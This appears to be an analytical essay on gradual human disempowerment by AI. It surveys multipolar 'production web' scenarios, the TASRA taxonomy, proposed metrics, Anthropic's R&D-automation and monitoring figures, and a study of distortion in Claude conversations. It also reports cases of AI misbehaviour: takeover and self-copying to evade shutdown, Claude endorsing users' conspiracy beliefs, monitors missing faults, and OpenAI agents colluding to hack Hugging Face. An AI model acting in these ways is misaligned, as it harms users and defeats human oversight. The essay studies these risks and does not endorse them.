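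A future permanently controlled by a few shareholders would still count as human disempowerment in the sense used here, so much of Roger's disagreement with the paper is about disempowerment of the species. The paper's conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), also claims in its title that the risk is existential, which requires a judgment about value. One participant in the discussion argued that humanity's potential would technically survive if a single billionaire ruled the Earth through obedient AI and most other people were dead. Another found that conclusion disgusting because so much human diversity would be lost.

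Roger thought complete disempowerment was unlikely if the world avoided a major war, people kept serious lying by AI systems rare, and no powerful society gave AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before it was confident that they shared human values. He agreed that if any of these conditions failed, the feedback described in the paper would make it hard to restore. An author replied that he could imagine serious disempowerment even if none of them completely failed. He also said gradual disempowerment interested him partly because it could make a takeover more likely, a link the paper had not worked out in detail.

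Roger expected the condition on AI rights to matter most of his three and to start failing first. It is also the most relevant to the question about money. As long as the law allows only humans and their companies to own things, the profits from AI must legally belong to humans, even if only to a few. If AI systems could own property, wealth could pass out of human ownership altogether.

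## Loss through many systems, intended by none

Carlsmith calls a loss of human power unintended if the AI systems' designers didn't intend it. If a system copies itself across the internet so that nobody can switch it off, its designers didn't intend that, but the system may be carrying out a plan to keep its power. A loss can also be unintended by everyone, including the AI systems. In that case designers, owners and users all want other things, no system seeks power, and people lose influence as a side effect.

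Even when "unintended" means unintended by a system's designers, it isn't always clear what counts. Carlsmith points out that AlphaGo's designers didn't foresee each of its moves, but they did intend it to play well. Designers may also have no intentions at all about some situations, such as how a robot should react to an asteroid impact. This is probably usual when many systems interact. Someone who designs a program to buy steel for one factory has intentions about the steel and the factory, but probably none about whether the world's factories should end up trading mainly with each other.

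### The production web

In March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch told several stories about this kind of loss in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means involving several powerful actors rather than one. In the first story, competing software companies sell "management assistants", programs that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the programs run their staff directly, and companies that hold back lose business. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. They join with factories whose robots can build almost anything to form a "production web", which can keep running without input from any company outside it.

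At first people benefit from this, because goods are cheap and workers replaced by machines get generous retirement packages. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail that would have shown them what was going on. Antitrust cases are also hard to bring, because they depend on showing harm to consumers, who are enjoying low prices. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies out.

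Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one version, the programs replace engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating, and governments demand regular reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract more of the business and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch calls the process common to these versions a "robust agent-agnostic process" and illustrates it with a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. He adds that persuading the whole group to skip the restaurant may be easier than persuading one member. In the production web, the process is competition to produce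 more. Replacing one company, or giving it a more considerate AI system, changes little if a competitor will take over its part.

Critch gives two explanations of the catastrophe and accepts both, as one can describe a human body in terms of chemistry or biology. In the first, many agents contributed and none was primarily responsible, so the obvious remedy is to give every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside. In the second, competition gradually excluded humans from running the world, which suggests making the competition less intense. Critch doesn't think all such processes are harmful. He supports a proposal to use market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI, which he hopes would protect society regardless of who took part.

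In his "flash war" stories, two hostile countries each build AI that watches for an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other they alert human officers, who have public orders to retaliate. In both versions, a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone, because each country deters a huge threat with another huge threat. A definition based on the outcome treats the two versions alike, but one based on what AI systems do has trouble with the second, in which AI contributes only a mistaken warning.

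Critch chose the endings, so their repetition isn't evidence that competition would have this effect. One reviewer of the post doubted its assumption that businesses always make the most efficient change, though they thought the post important enough to assign to everyone they mentored. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

The stories include deliberate actions as well as side effects. In the fastest version, automated organizations spread favourable news about themselves, fortify their factories and send armed drones to visit national leaders. Carlsmith would presumably call that misaligned power-seeking, even though no single system is in charge. We need a simpler case to see whether people could lose power without any person or system seeking it.

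### A difference in growth rates

Suppose that firms in which people approve the important decisions produce 95% of the world's output and grow by 5% a year. Other firms have dropped human approval and can therefore act faster. They produce the remaining 5% and grow by 15% a year. These numbers are invented for illustration. If total output starts at 100, then after t years the firms with human approval produce 95 × 1.05^t and the firms without it produce 5 × 1.15^t. The two groups are equal when

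(1.15 / 1.05)^t = 95 / 5 = 19,

which gives t = ln 19 / ln(1.15 / 1.05), or about 32 years. After another 32 years the original shares have swapped, and firms without human approval produce 95% of everything.

The shift starts slowly. Firms with human approval still have 88% of output after ten years and about 75% after twenty. These firms never shrink, and by the time the two groups have equal output, they are producing nearly five times as much as at the start, so the people who run them may feel they are doing very well. The shift occurs even though the model does not represent anyone as wanting control.

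The result is very sensitive to the gap in growth. In the table, firms with human approval always grow by 5% a year.

| Annual growth of firms without human approval | Years until the two groups are equal | Years until firms without approval have 95% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 156 | 312 |
| 10% | 63 | 127 |
| 15% | 32 | 65 |
| 25% | 17 | 34 |
| 50% | 8 | 17 |

The starting share matters much less. If firms without human approval begin with 1% of output rather than 5%, and grow by 15% a year, they draw level about 18 years later. Much therefore depends on how much human approval slows a firm's growth. If people only need to set broad aims and review the results once a month, the gap in growth rates could be so small that governments would have centuries to respond. If people have to approve thousands of deals a day, the gap could be enormous.

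The model leaves out regulation. A law could require human approval, or a tax could slow the faster firms. Cutting their growth from 15% to 10% would roughly double the time before they caught up.

It also leaves out ownership. People might own all the firms that have dropped human approval, and shareholders who can change what a firm does still have power over it. Shareholders who only collect dividends have an income but no say in how the firm uses the rest of its resources.

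Human demand is missing too. Firms that sell only to people can't outgrow people's spending indefinitely. The production web avoids this limit because its companies buy from one another, but anyone who doubts that such a closed economy could form should also doubt that the faster growth would last. Growth of 15% a year would multiply output about 8,800 times over 65 years, and shortages of land or energy might stop it long before then.

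Other omissions make the change in the model too slow. Firms that require human approval could drop the requirement once they saw their rivals pulling ahead, and each one that did so would shift its whole output to the automated side at once. Automated firms might also prefer to deal with each other, and their advantage would then grow with their numbers.

### Who acted, and what they meant

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, offers a third way of classifying catastrophes. It starts from the people who created the technology, rather than from the outcome or the AI system's behaviour, and considers who acted, whether they acted as a unified group, and whether they meant to cause harm.

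They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1. If so, they ask in turn whether the group expected a major effect on society, whether it expected a serious risk, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state.

| Type | What the creators did or meant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is primarily accountable | The production web |
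| 2. Bigger than expected | They expected no major effect on society | Hate speech that a company generated to test its filters leaks onto the internet |
| 3. Worse than expected | They expected a major effect but no serious risk | A popular email assistant gradually makes its users distrust each other |
| 4. Wilful indifference | They expected a serious risk but did not intend harm | A company ignores signs that its software creates problems for users |
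| 5. Criminal weaponization | They intended harm and were not acting for a state | Terrorists build AI to attack people |
| 6. State weaponization | They intended harm and were acting for a state | A government uses AI in a war |

Each question has only two answers, so every case fits somewhere. Critch and Russell admit that this doesn't make the taxonomy useful. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, but it would be uninformative. Critch and Russell chose to sort by accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might prevent them.

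This classification separates some cases that Carlsmith groups together. When a company's AI system seizes power against the company's wishes, the case is Type 3 if the company expected its product to change society but saw no serious danger, and Type 4 if it saw the danger and carried on. The fictional coup by Nathan Reeves, whose AI systems obey him, is Type 5 or 6, depending on whether he counts as acting for the state.

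Type 1 concerns only the creators of AI systems, so the taxonomy can establish that no person or organization planned a catastrophe but leave open whether any AI system did. For example, a thousand companies with no common leadership could release a thousand power-seeking systems. The taxonomy also doesn't measure how bad the result is. The email assistant does real damage, but its users haven't lost their power over the future.

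The clearest real example of Type 1 harm is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The crash shows that programs can jointly produce a result that none of their owners wanted. It is weak evidence about permanent disempowerment, though, because people stepped in and reversed the damage.

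### Misaligned rivals and obedient systems

Carlsmith's category includes worlds with many competing AI systems, provided they are misaligned. He thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and those systems were driving most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. The growth model meets something like the second condition but not the first. If people still lost their influence, an outcome-based definition would include the loss, but Carlsmith's category would not.

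Critch and Russell tell a smaller story that shows how obedient systems could disempower people. Scientists publish an algorithm that answers questions about people from public information, and employers use it to ask whether each applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, so more of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and it directs them to the unemployed. The arrests become new data, which raises the predicted risk for the same people. The algorithm only answers questions and has no plan to keep anyone poor. The story illustrates the mechanism but falls well short of the catastrophe, because the algorithm harms a section of society rather than nearly everyone.

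Bales mentions in passing the larger possibility that many systems with narrow goals might together disenfranchise humanity, even if none of them aimed to. One program might set freight prices for a week and another might choose which factories get electricity for a night. Power over civilization wouldn't help either program do its task, but if such programs made nearly all the decisions, people might have little say in the overall result. Bales doesn't argue that this is likely.

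Safety engineering offers some support for the general idea. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt a method that engineers use in industries where accidents can be disastrous. Older methods work well when an accident can be traced to a broken part. This method treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement, including its people and organizations, so engineers can also use it to find dangers in how sound parts interact. Barrett and colleagues stress that a hazard could arise even if every AI system operated exactly as its developers trained it to. However, they apply the method only to a simple control system and leave arrangements with several AI agents for later work.

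Chin and colleagues' account of control helps explain why it may not be enough for each part of a system to be good. They distinguish vertical alignment, between the goals of a part and those of the whole, from horizontal alignment, between the goals of different parts. A shipping company's AI system and a port's can each serve their owner faithfully while working against each other. Making them more faithful wouldn't resolve the conflict and could worsen it.

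It can be hard to tell whether a group of systems seeks power. Carlsmith allows that simple systems might interact in unexpected ways and together behave like an agent nobody designed. If that combined agent planned strategically and tried to keep its power, the case would fall within his category, even if no component had a faulty goal of its own. Critch avoids calling his processes agents because he thinks the term would confuse more than it helped. That seems wise for markets. Competition can eliminate slow firms without a model of the world or a plan to survive, and calling it an agent would blur the difference between a market and a machine that resists being switched off.

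A coalition would be much easier to classify. Bales imagines a group of AI systems that could easily seize control of civilization and sign a binding contract to do so, because control would help each of them reach even a modest goal. Those systems would intend the takeover, although each would want it only as a means to its goal.

### A failure of human cooperation?

People who study AI alignment might reply that in the harmless-looking cases, humans have failed to coordinate. If companies drop human approval because they can't agree to keep it, the fault lies with the companies, their governments and the rules of the market.

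An invented example shows what the reply gets right. Two rival companies each decide whether to keep human approval, and a score represents how satisfied each board would be with its profit and control together. If both keep approval, each board scores 10, and if both drop it, each scores 7. If only one company drops it, that company's board scores 12 and its rival's scores 4. Each board does better by dropping approval whatever its rival does, since this raises its score from 10 to 12 if the rival keeps approval and from 4 to 7 if the rival drops it. Both therefore drop it and score 7, although both would have preferred 10.

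An honest AI adviser that served only one of the boards, and had no way to influence the other, would have to recommend dropping approval. Making the adviser more loyal wouldn't help, because the companies lack an agreement that somebody can enforce. A fine of 4 points for dropping approval would help, because a board that dropped it would then score 8 or 3, compared with 10 or 4 for keeping it.

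Critch and Russell call the general problem "multi/multi delegation", in which many people rely on many AI systems. "Single/single delegation" involves one person and one system. Critch thinks researchers should concentrate on multi/multi delegation. Carlsmith disagrees, and says he would feel substantially better about the future if developers could reliably align one system with one person. One reason might be that well-aligned AI advisers would warn their clients of the danger and help draft an agreement to avoid it. A few governments also have authority over most of the leading AI companies, so an agreement might not need many signatures.

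This is a good reason to doubt that obedient and highly capable systems would lead people into disaster without anyone noticing. It also raises the question of what "obedient" means. Suppose a board tells its AI chief executive to stop consulting it because the meetings slow the company down. The system complies, and over the following years makes thousands of decisions that the board would have disliked. If the system could see that the company was helping to ruin its own shareholders and said nothing, most people would call it misaligned, however literally it had followed the instruction. A loss that nobody intends therefore requires either that the systems are too narrow to see the collective result, like the program that buys steel, or that they warn people who then fail to agree on what to do.

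Both conditions are plausible. Most software doesn't track the whole economy, and governments have not stopped climate change despite decades of warnings. But nobody has yet observed how people would negotiate with the help of advisers more capable than themselves, so it is too early to be confident either way.

Even if the reply is correct about the cause, people could still lose their power. Somebody who can no longer influence her country's laws is in the same position whether a machine outwitted the government or a thousand boards failed to reach an agreement. The cause affects who is to blame and what might have prevented the loss, so it would matter a great deal when setting priorities, but it is no reason to exclude the case from a definition based on outcomes.

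The reply also separates human causes from AI causes too neatly. Companies competed just as hard a century ago, but they still needed people. Capable AI lets them act on the competitive pressure to replace people, so calling the result purely a human failure leaves out part of the cause.

### Systems that people can neither understand nor do without

People can lose power unintentionally through competition, but they may also lose it by coming to depend on systems that have grown too complex for them to understand. Critch and Russell compare them to ants that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees.

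In one of Critch and Russell's stories, neighbouring governments use a company's AI software to negotiate treaties. The software learns to do whatever makes officials use it more. It settles each short-term dispute, to the relief of the staff involved, but the agreements between the governments become increasingly complicated, until the governments can't manage foreign affairs without it. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent. Critch and Russell class this as Type 3 because one company built the software and expected it to do good.

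It is less clear whether this is misaligned power-seeking. If the software wrote complicated treaties because it had worked out that they would make it indispensable, it was seeking power in Carlsmith's sense. Training might instead have reinforced a negotiating style that happened to increase use, without the software understanding why. The governments would be equally dependent on the software in both cases.

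Complexity can also build up without a faulty objective. If 10 systems can each affect all the others, inspectors might need to check how 45 pairs interact. With 100 systems, they might need to check 4,950 pairs, 110 times as many, as well as effects that involve three or more systems. Critch draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of tightly coupled systems, in which trouble in one part quickly affects the others. He suggests that building such systems can itself be a robust process, because engineers often fix the problems of one tight connection by adding another.

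It may also become impossible to say who is responsible. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability is diluted when several teams or organizations share it, until nobody is answerable for a bad result. AI agents can extend the chain by starting further agents, and language models can train other language models, so no one ends up responsible. This could make a harmful arrangement harder to correct, since people who want to change it wouldn't know whom to ask. But it wouldn't by itself mean that they had lost power, because a government that is able to switch off a system can do so without knowing who was at fault.

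Not understanding a system is a different problem from depending on it. Few passengers understand how a lift works, but they can take the stairs, while someone with diabetes may understand insulin well and still need it every day. People with both problems are much worse off, because they can't judge whether a system still serves them and can't do without it long enough to find out. Barrett and colleagues note a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines people's control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Dependence through complexity is mostly passive, and officials may keep signing every decision long after they can no longer evaluate it.

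Whether such a loss is permanent depends on how much harm people would suffer without the systems. In the 2023 version of the production web, Critch and Russell allow for a better ending than extinction, in which people agree to shut the companies down and live through decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. That would be a terrible disaster, but people would have regained their power over the future. The harm from a shutdown would grow as people who could work without the systems retired. At some point a shutdown might kill so many people that no government would order it, even though it was still technically possible.

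Critch and Russell want one or more institutions to watch over what they call the "algorithmic economy" as a whole and assess whether humanity could still shut it down or redirect it. The assessment would have to consider the cost of a shutdown as well as the legal right to order one. It would not depend on finding a culprit or a machine with bad intentions.

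## Recognizing disempowerment while it is happening

Critch and Russell want an institution that would assess whether humanity could still redirect the automated economy. It would need evidence that people were losing that ability. A coup leaves plenty of evidence, because it happens on a particular day and particular people give the orders. When the loss is gradual, the usual signs of trouble may be missing, and people may depend on AI for the information they would use to look for other signs.

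### What could hide the loss

People usually find out that an institution is failing them when they become poorer, sicker or less safe. Kulveit and colleagues expect that relative disempowerment could instead come with rapid growth, less crime and more efficient public services. Rising wages wouldn't show that the economy will keep needing workers either. In a simple model that they base on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

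Culture could also flourish while the people who make it lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work and reach wider audiences, but whose cultures are marginal within the states where they live.

Growth figures don't measure who is in charge, so they can't settle whether people are losing power. Prosperity isn't evidence of disempowerment, and someone who assumes that every improvement hides a loss of power holds a theory that no good news could count against.

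Offices can survive long after they lose their power. Rome continued to appoint consuls, once the highest elected magistrates of the republic, for more than five centuries after Augustus took control of the state. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, voter turnout and changes of government could likewise look normal while politicians left AI to draft and interpret laws. Official records would do little to reveal this, because they usually show who signed a decision but not whether that person could have made a different one.

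It is also unclear what to compare an institution with. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many social systems have no external reference point for how well they serve people. Comparisons with the past are difficult because people now want different things, and comparisons between countries fail if every country is changing in the same direction. A country that kept AI out of its institutions might serve as a control, though it would probably differ from the others in wealth and politics too. Nobody has lived in an economy that didn't need human workers, so it is easy to overlook how much protection people get from being needed.

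Surveys may not be a reliable substitute, because AI could influence the answers. Culture has always shaped what people want. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. Suppose AI systems write most of what people read, and 90% of citizens say they are satisfied with automated government. They may be well governed, or they may have learned to want what they are getting. People often change their minds for good reasons, so a change in preferences isn't necessarily a loss of power. The worrying kind of influence is one that people would reject if they understood it, and a satisfaction survey can't distinguish that from ordinary persuasion.

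Governments would have similar trouble with their own information. Chin and colleagues list distortion, insufficient detail and lagging indicators among the ways the sensing stage of a control loop can fail. A ministry's AI system might summarize complaints in a way that makes its own performance look better. National averages might not show a loss of human judgment confined to the courts. Figures showing a shortage of experienced judges might not appear until the last of them had retired.

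Even perfect information about the present wouldn't prove that a loss of power was permanent, because permanence depends on which futures remain possible. If people take a port back from its automated operator, they show that the loss was reversible, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it was permanent, since a better attempt might have worked. People who wait for proof of permanence before acting will get it too late, if at all, so signs that reversal is becoming harder are more useful.

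### What the proposed metrics would measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics. Each would provide some information about human influence but leave an important question unanswered.

| Proposed metric | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | How much income people earn by working | Whether the rest goes to human owners |
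| AI's share of national income, as a category separate from labour and capital | How much production relies on AI | Who decides how to use the proceeds |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | How much companies delegate | Whether their boards could overrule the systems |
| Amount that AI systems spend without supervision | How much money moves without human approval | What limits people set, and what the money buys |
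| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Which industries are gaining resources | Who owns and directs them |
| Share of popular content that AI mainly creates | Who or what produces culture | Whose ideas it contains, and whether it changes anyone's mind |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | How many people AI could influence closely | Whether it changes their choices |
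| Tests of AI's ability to persuade people or create ideologies | What AI systems could do | Whether they do it in practice |
| Complexity of legislation | How hard the law is to understand | Whether people can still change it |
| Role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces | Where the state needs fewer people | Who commands the systems |
| Effect of democratic procedures on outcomes | Whether voting still makes a difference | Whether voters formed their wishes freely |

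Most of these metrics track the presence of AI more closely than the power of people. Legislation, for example, may become more complex without AI, as tax law has, and an AI assistant might make a long statute easier for an ordinary citizen to follow. Measuring who creates culture would overstate AI's influence in some cases and understate it in others. It would count a politician's own argument as AI's work if she had AI write it up, and a chatbot's opinions as human work if a columnist repeated them in his own words.

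AI's share of national income would also depend heavily on accounting rules. Suppose a law firm charges £1,000 for a contract, pays £5 to use an AI system, and saves £700 worth of a lawyer's time. Statisticians could attribute 0.5% of the contract's price to AI, based on what the firm paid, or 70%, based on the time it saved. Either rule could be useful if applied consistently, but a threshold for concern set under one rule would be meaningless under the other.

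The metric for security forces would be more directly informative, because it would track how much rulers still depend on people who can refuse their orders. It wouldn't show whether a dictator, an elected government or the AI systems themselves had gained the power, but that matters less if the aim is to detect whether nearly everyone else has lost it.

The effect of democratic procedures on outcomes is the closest of these metrics to disempowerment itself, but measuring it requires estimating what would have happened if people had voted differently. Political scientists sometimes compare places where a party narrowly won with places where it narrowly lost. If these places are otherwise similar, a later difference in policy is probably due to the election. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because voters may be powerless or may already have the policy they want. Researchers could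 then check whether policy changes when public opinion does, though AI may have helped change that opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues list two of these difficulties as open research questions: how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and where the critical thresholds are. They also want to track how changes in one area affect another, for instance through AI's role in lobbying. This could help, because several changes together have fewer innocent explanations than any one alone. If labour's share of income fell, AI companies spent more on lobbying and elections had less effect on policy, the case for concern would be fairly strong. It would be weaker than if the three changes were independent, though, because the spread of AI could affect all of them at once.

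### Illustration: a slow decline in noisy figures

An invented example suggests that ordinary yearly fluctuations aren't the main difficulty in recognizing a gradual decline. Suppose a measure of human influence falls by 0.3 points a year, and each annual reading also contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard deviation of the noise is then more than three times the yearly decline.

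If an analyst fits a straight line to n annual readings, the standard error of its slope is

1 / √(n(n² − 1) / 12).

With eight readings, the standard error of the slope is 0.154, so the expected slope is 1.9 standard errors from zero. With nine, the standard error is 0.129 and the expected slope is 2.3 standard errors from zero, above the conventional threshold of two. An analyst with nine readings would have a little over a 60% chance of finding a slope that passes the threshold. Noise that carried over from one year to the next would delay detection, but doubling the size of the independent noise would raise the number of readings needed only from nine to 13.

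Suppose the measure is the percentage of cases in which ministers depart from an AI system's recommendation, and it is falling. The advice may have improved, so ministers rightly follow it more often. They may no longer feel able to question it, or the system may have learned to recommend whatever they would have done anyway. The percentage would fall in all three cases, so another 20 readings wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

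An experiment might show whether ministers agree with the AI system or defer to it. In a random sample of cases, they could write down their decisions before seeing its recommendation. If their decisions usually matched the recommendation, they would be agreeing with the system. If they usually changed their minds after seeing it, they would be deferring, and somebody would have to investigate whether they had good reasons. The experiment would show how ministers reached their decisions, but not whether they could still get rid of the system.

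### How much of its research Claude leads

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development it had delegated to its AI model, Claude. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The research organization Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, at which AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work but had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

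IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model then judged how automated they were.

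A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as ordinary noise, and if Claude's ratings were reasonably accurate, it is good evidence that Anthropic was delegating much more of its research. But it doesn't show who has power, because the share would rise in the same way whether power was passing from the company's staff to its executives or from humans to AI. The index also counts kinds of work rather than the importance of the decisions involved. A large share could consist mostly of routine programming, while a much smaller one could include designing the systems that monitor other AI systems.

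The quality of human supervision matters too. At AL4, one supervisor may read Claude's results carefully and often reject them, while another approves everything because there is no time to check. To find out whether people at Anthropic were losing control of the research, an investigator would also need to know how often supervisors overruled Claude, whether they would catch a serious mistake, who chose the research priorities, and how long the company could continue without Claude. Even at a share of 100%, people could still be in control if they chose the aims and could stop the work.

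Anthropic's other figures help a little. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system checked every action before an agent could carry it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks. About 50 of those transcripts reached a human.

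People therefore examined only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the second system flagged. That may be sensible if most flags are false alarms, and human managers don't inspect everything their staff do either. But a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed their mistakes. Software did most of this supervision, so how strongly it indicates human power depends on whether people could detect and correct faults in the software.

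Outsiders have few ways to check such figures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that empirical information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Early transparency laws don't focus on this automation. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. These evaluators could test whether the ratings were accurate, and perhaps whether supervisors were actually overseeing the work.

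### Loss in a conversation and loss of a civilization

Researchers have also looked for disempowerment among people who use AI in everyday life. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, uses a definition of situational disempowerment that covers distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

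The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They measured potential because a transcript rarely reveals what a user truly values or does afterwards. In tests against human ratings, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level, and the smaller model kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed at least moderate potential or a related warning sign.

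Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude agreed with users that there were elaborate plots against them. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

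The researchers found signs of actual distortion in even fewer cases. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and taken a distorted action in 0.018%. Some sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me". The researchers found no demonstrable case of a distorted value judgment, but they think their figures are probably a lower bound because people may not notice the harm or may not return to tell Claude about it.

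How users reacted bears on whether people would recognize a larger loss of power. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share of favourable ratings was above average for conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion and for those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. It was much lower for those in which users had taken actions they regretted. Approval seems to have fallen only when people realized something had gone wrong. A government that judged automated services by user satisfaction could miss the same kind of harm on a larger scale.

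The rated conversations also show a real trend that the researchers could detect but not explain. In a sample of more than 500,000 of them from late 2024 to late 2025, potential disempowerment became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It rose even within the high-risk subjects, so a change in what people talked about couldn't fully explain it. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

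None of this measures humanity's power over its future. If an AI service had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates applied, about 76,000 would show a severe potential to distort beliefs. That could be a serious problem for the people affected, but if their mistakes differed, society might govern itself just as well. A much weaker influence could matter more if it pushed millions of voters the same way.

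Humanity could also lose power without any distortion of individuals' beliefs, values or actions. Everybody might understand the world accurately, know what they valued and act accordingly, but have no way to influence an economy that no longer needed them. The researchers acknowledge that the gradual scenario could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. They suggest that the two could be connected if teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone but produced work that reflected human values less well. Their conversation data can't test this, because that would require following teams and their effects on the economy over time.

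### Illustration: when reversal becomes impossible

Even with an ideal measure, people would have to decide when to act. Another invented example shows why waiting for an obvious loss could be a mistake. Suppose human leverage, meaning people's combined ability to force a change through votes, laws, spending, strikes and other means, starts at 100 and falls by 10% a year. The leverage needed to reverse course starts at 20 and rises by 8% a year, perhaps because companies and public services are becoming more dependent on AI.

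| Years from the start | Human leverage | Leverage needed to reverse course | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 73 | 25 | 48 |
| 6 | 53 | 32 | 21 |
| 8 | 43 | 37 | 6 |
| 9 | 39 | 40 | −1 |

The two quantities are equal when

100 × 0.9^t = 20 × 1.08^t,

which gives t = ln 5 / ln 1.2, or about 8.8 years. After that people can no longer reverse course, although they still have about 39% of their original leverage. They may continue to win elections, court cases and pay disputes. Nothing dramatic has to happen in the ninth year, because leverage falls slightly less in that year than in the one before.

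A government that waited until people had lost half their leverage would act after 6.6 years, a little over two years before their leverage fell to the required level. A reform that took three years would come too late. The government would have much more time if it could stop dependence from growing. With the required leverage fixed at 20, people's leverage wouldn't fall to that level for more than 15 years.

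The slow, noisy measure in the earlier illustration could also leave little time to respond. If the first reading came at the start, the ninth would arrive after eight years, about ten months before reversal became impossible. By then, the analyst might be confident of a decline but still be arguing about what it meant.

Real leverage isn't a single number, and it might not decline smoothly. A scandal could unite the public and restore some of it, or a new technology could make AI systems easier to replace. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly compare the capabilities of AI systems with people's capacity to control them. They caution that neither has an agreed measure, that a growing gap may still leave adequate safeguards, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The example therefore can't be used to work out when people would lose the ability to change course, but it does show that they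 could lose it while they still had considerable influence over other things.

### Warnings with a date

Misaligned power-seeking might be easier to notice. A system that steals money or resists shutdown does something specific, and its operators may have records of it. Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for failures by weaker AI systems that alert people to the danger before stronger systems can do worse. Such a warning could come long before anybody lost power over the future.

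Carlsmith doubts that warning shots would be enough. People may recognize a problem without knowing how to solve it, or may adopt a fix that works only on the failures they have seen. If AI improves quickly, much more capable systems may arrive soon after the first serious failure. Some developers may continue anyway because they judge the danger differently or expect to gain more than they risk. And a system that behaves well for strategic reasons may give no warning.

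An incident in July 2026 had several features of a warning shot. OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. It describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board without authorization. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it. Greenblatt had earlier doubted that gradual disempowerment would be existential by itself.

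The Decoder describes METR's call for fuller independent investigations of such incidents. Investigators would establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, but investigators would at least know where to begin. A gradual loss of human power might involve no attack, failed safeguard or disobedient system for them to investigate.

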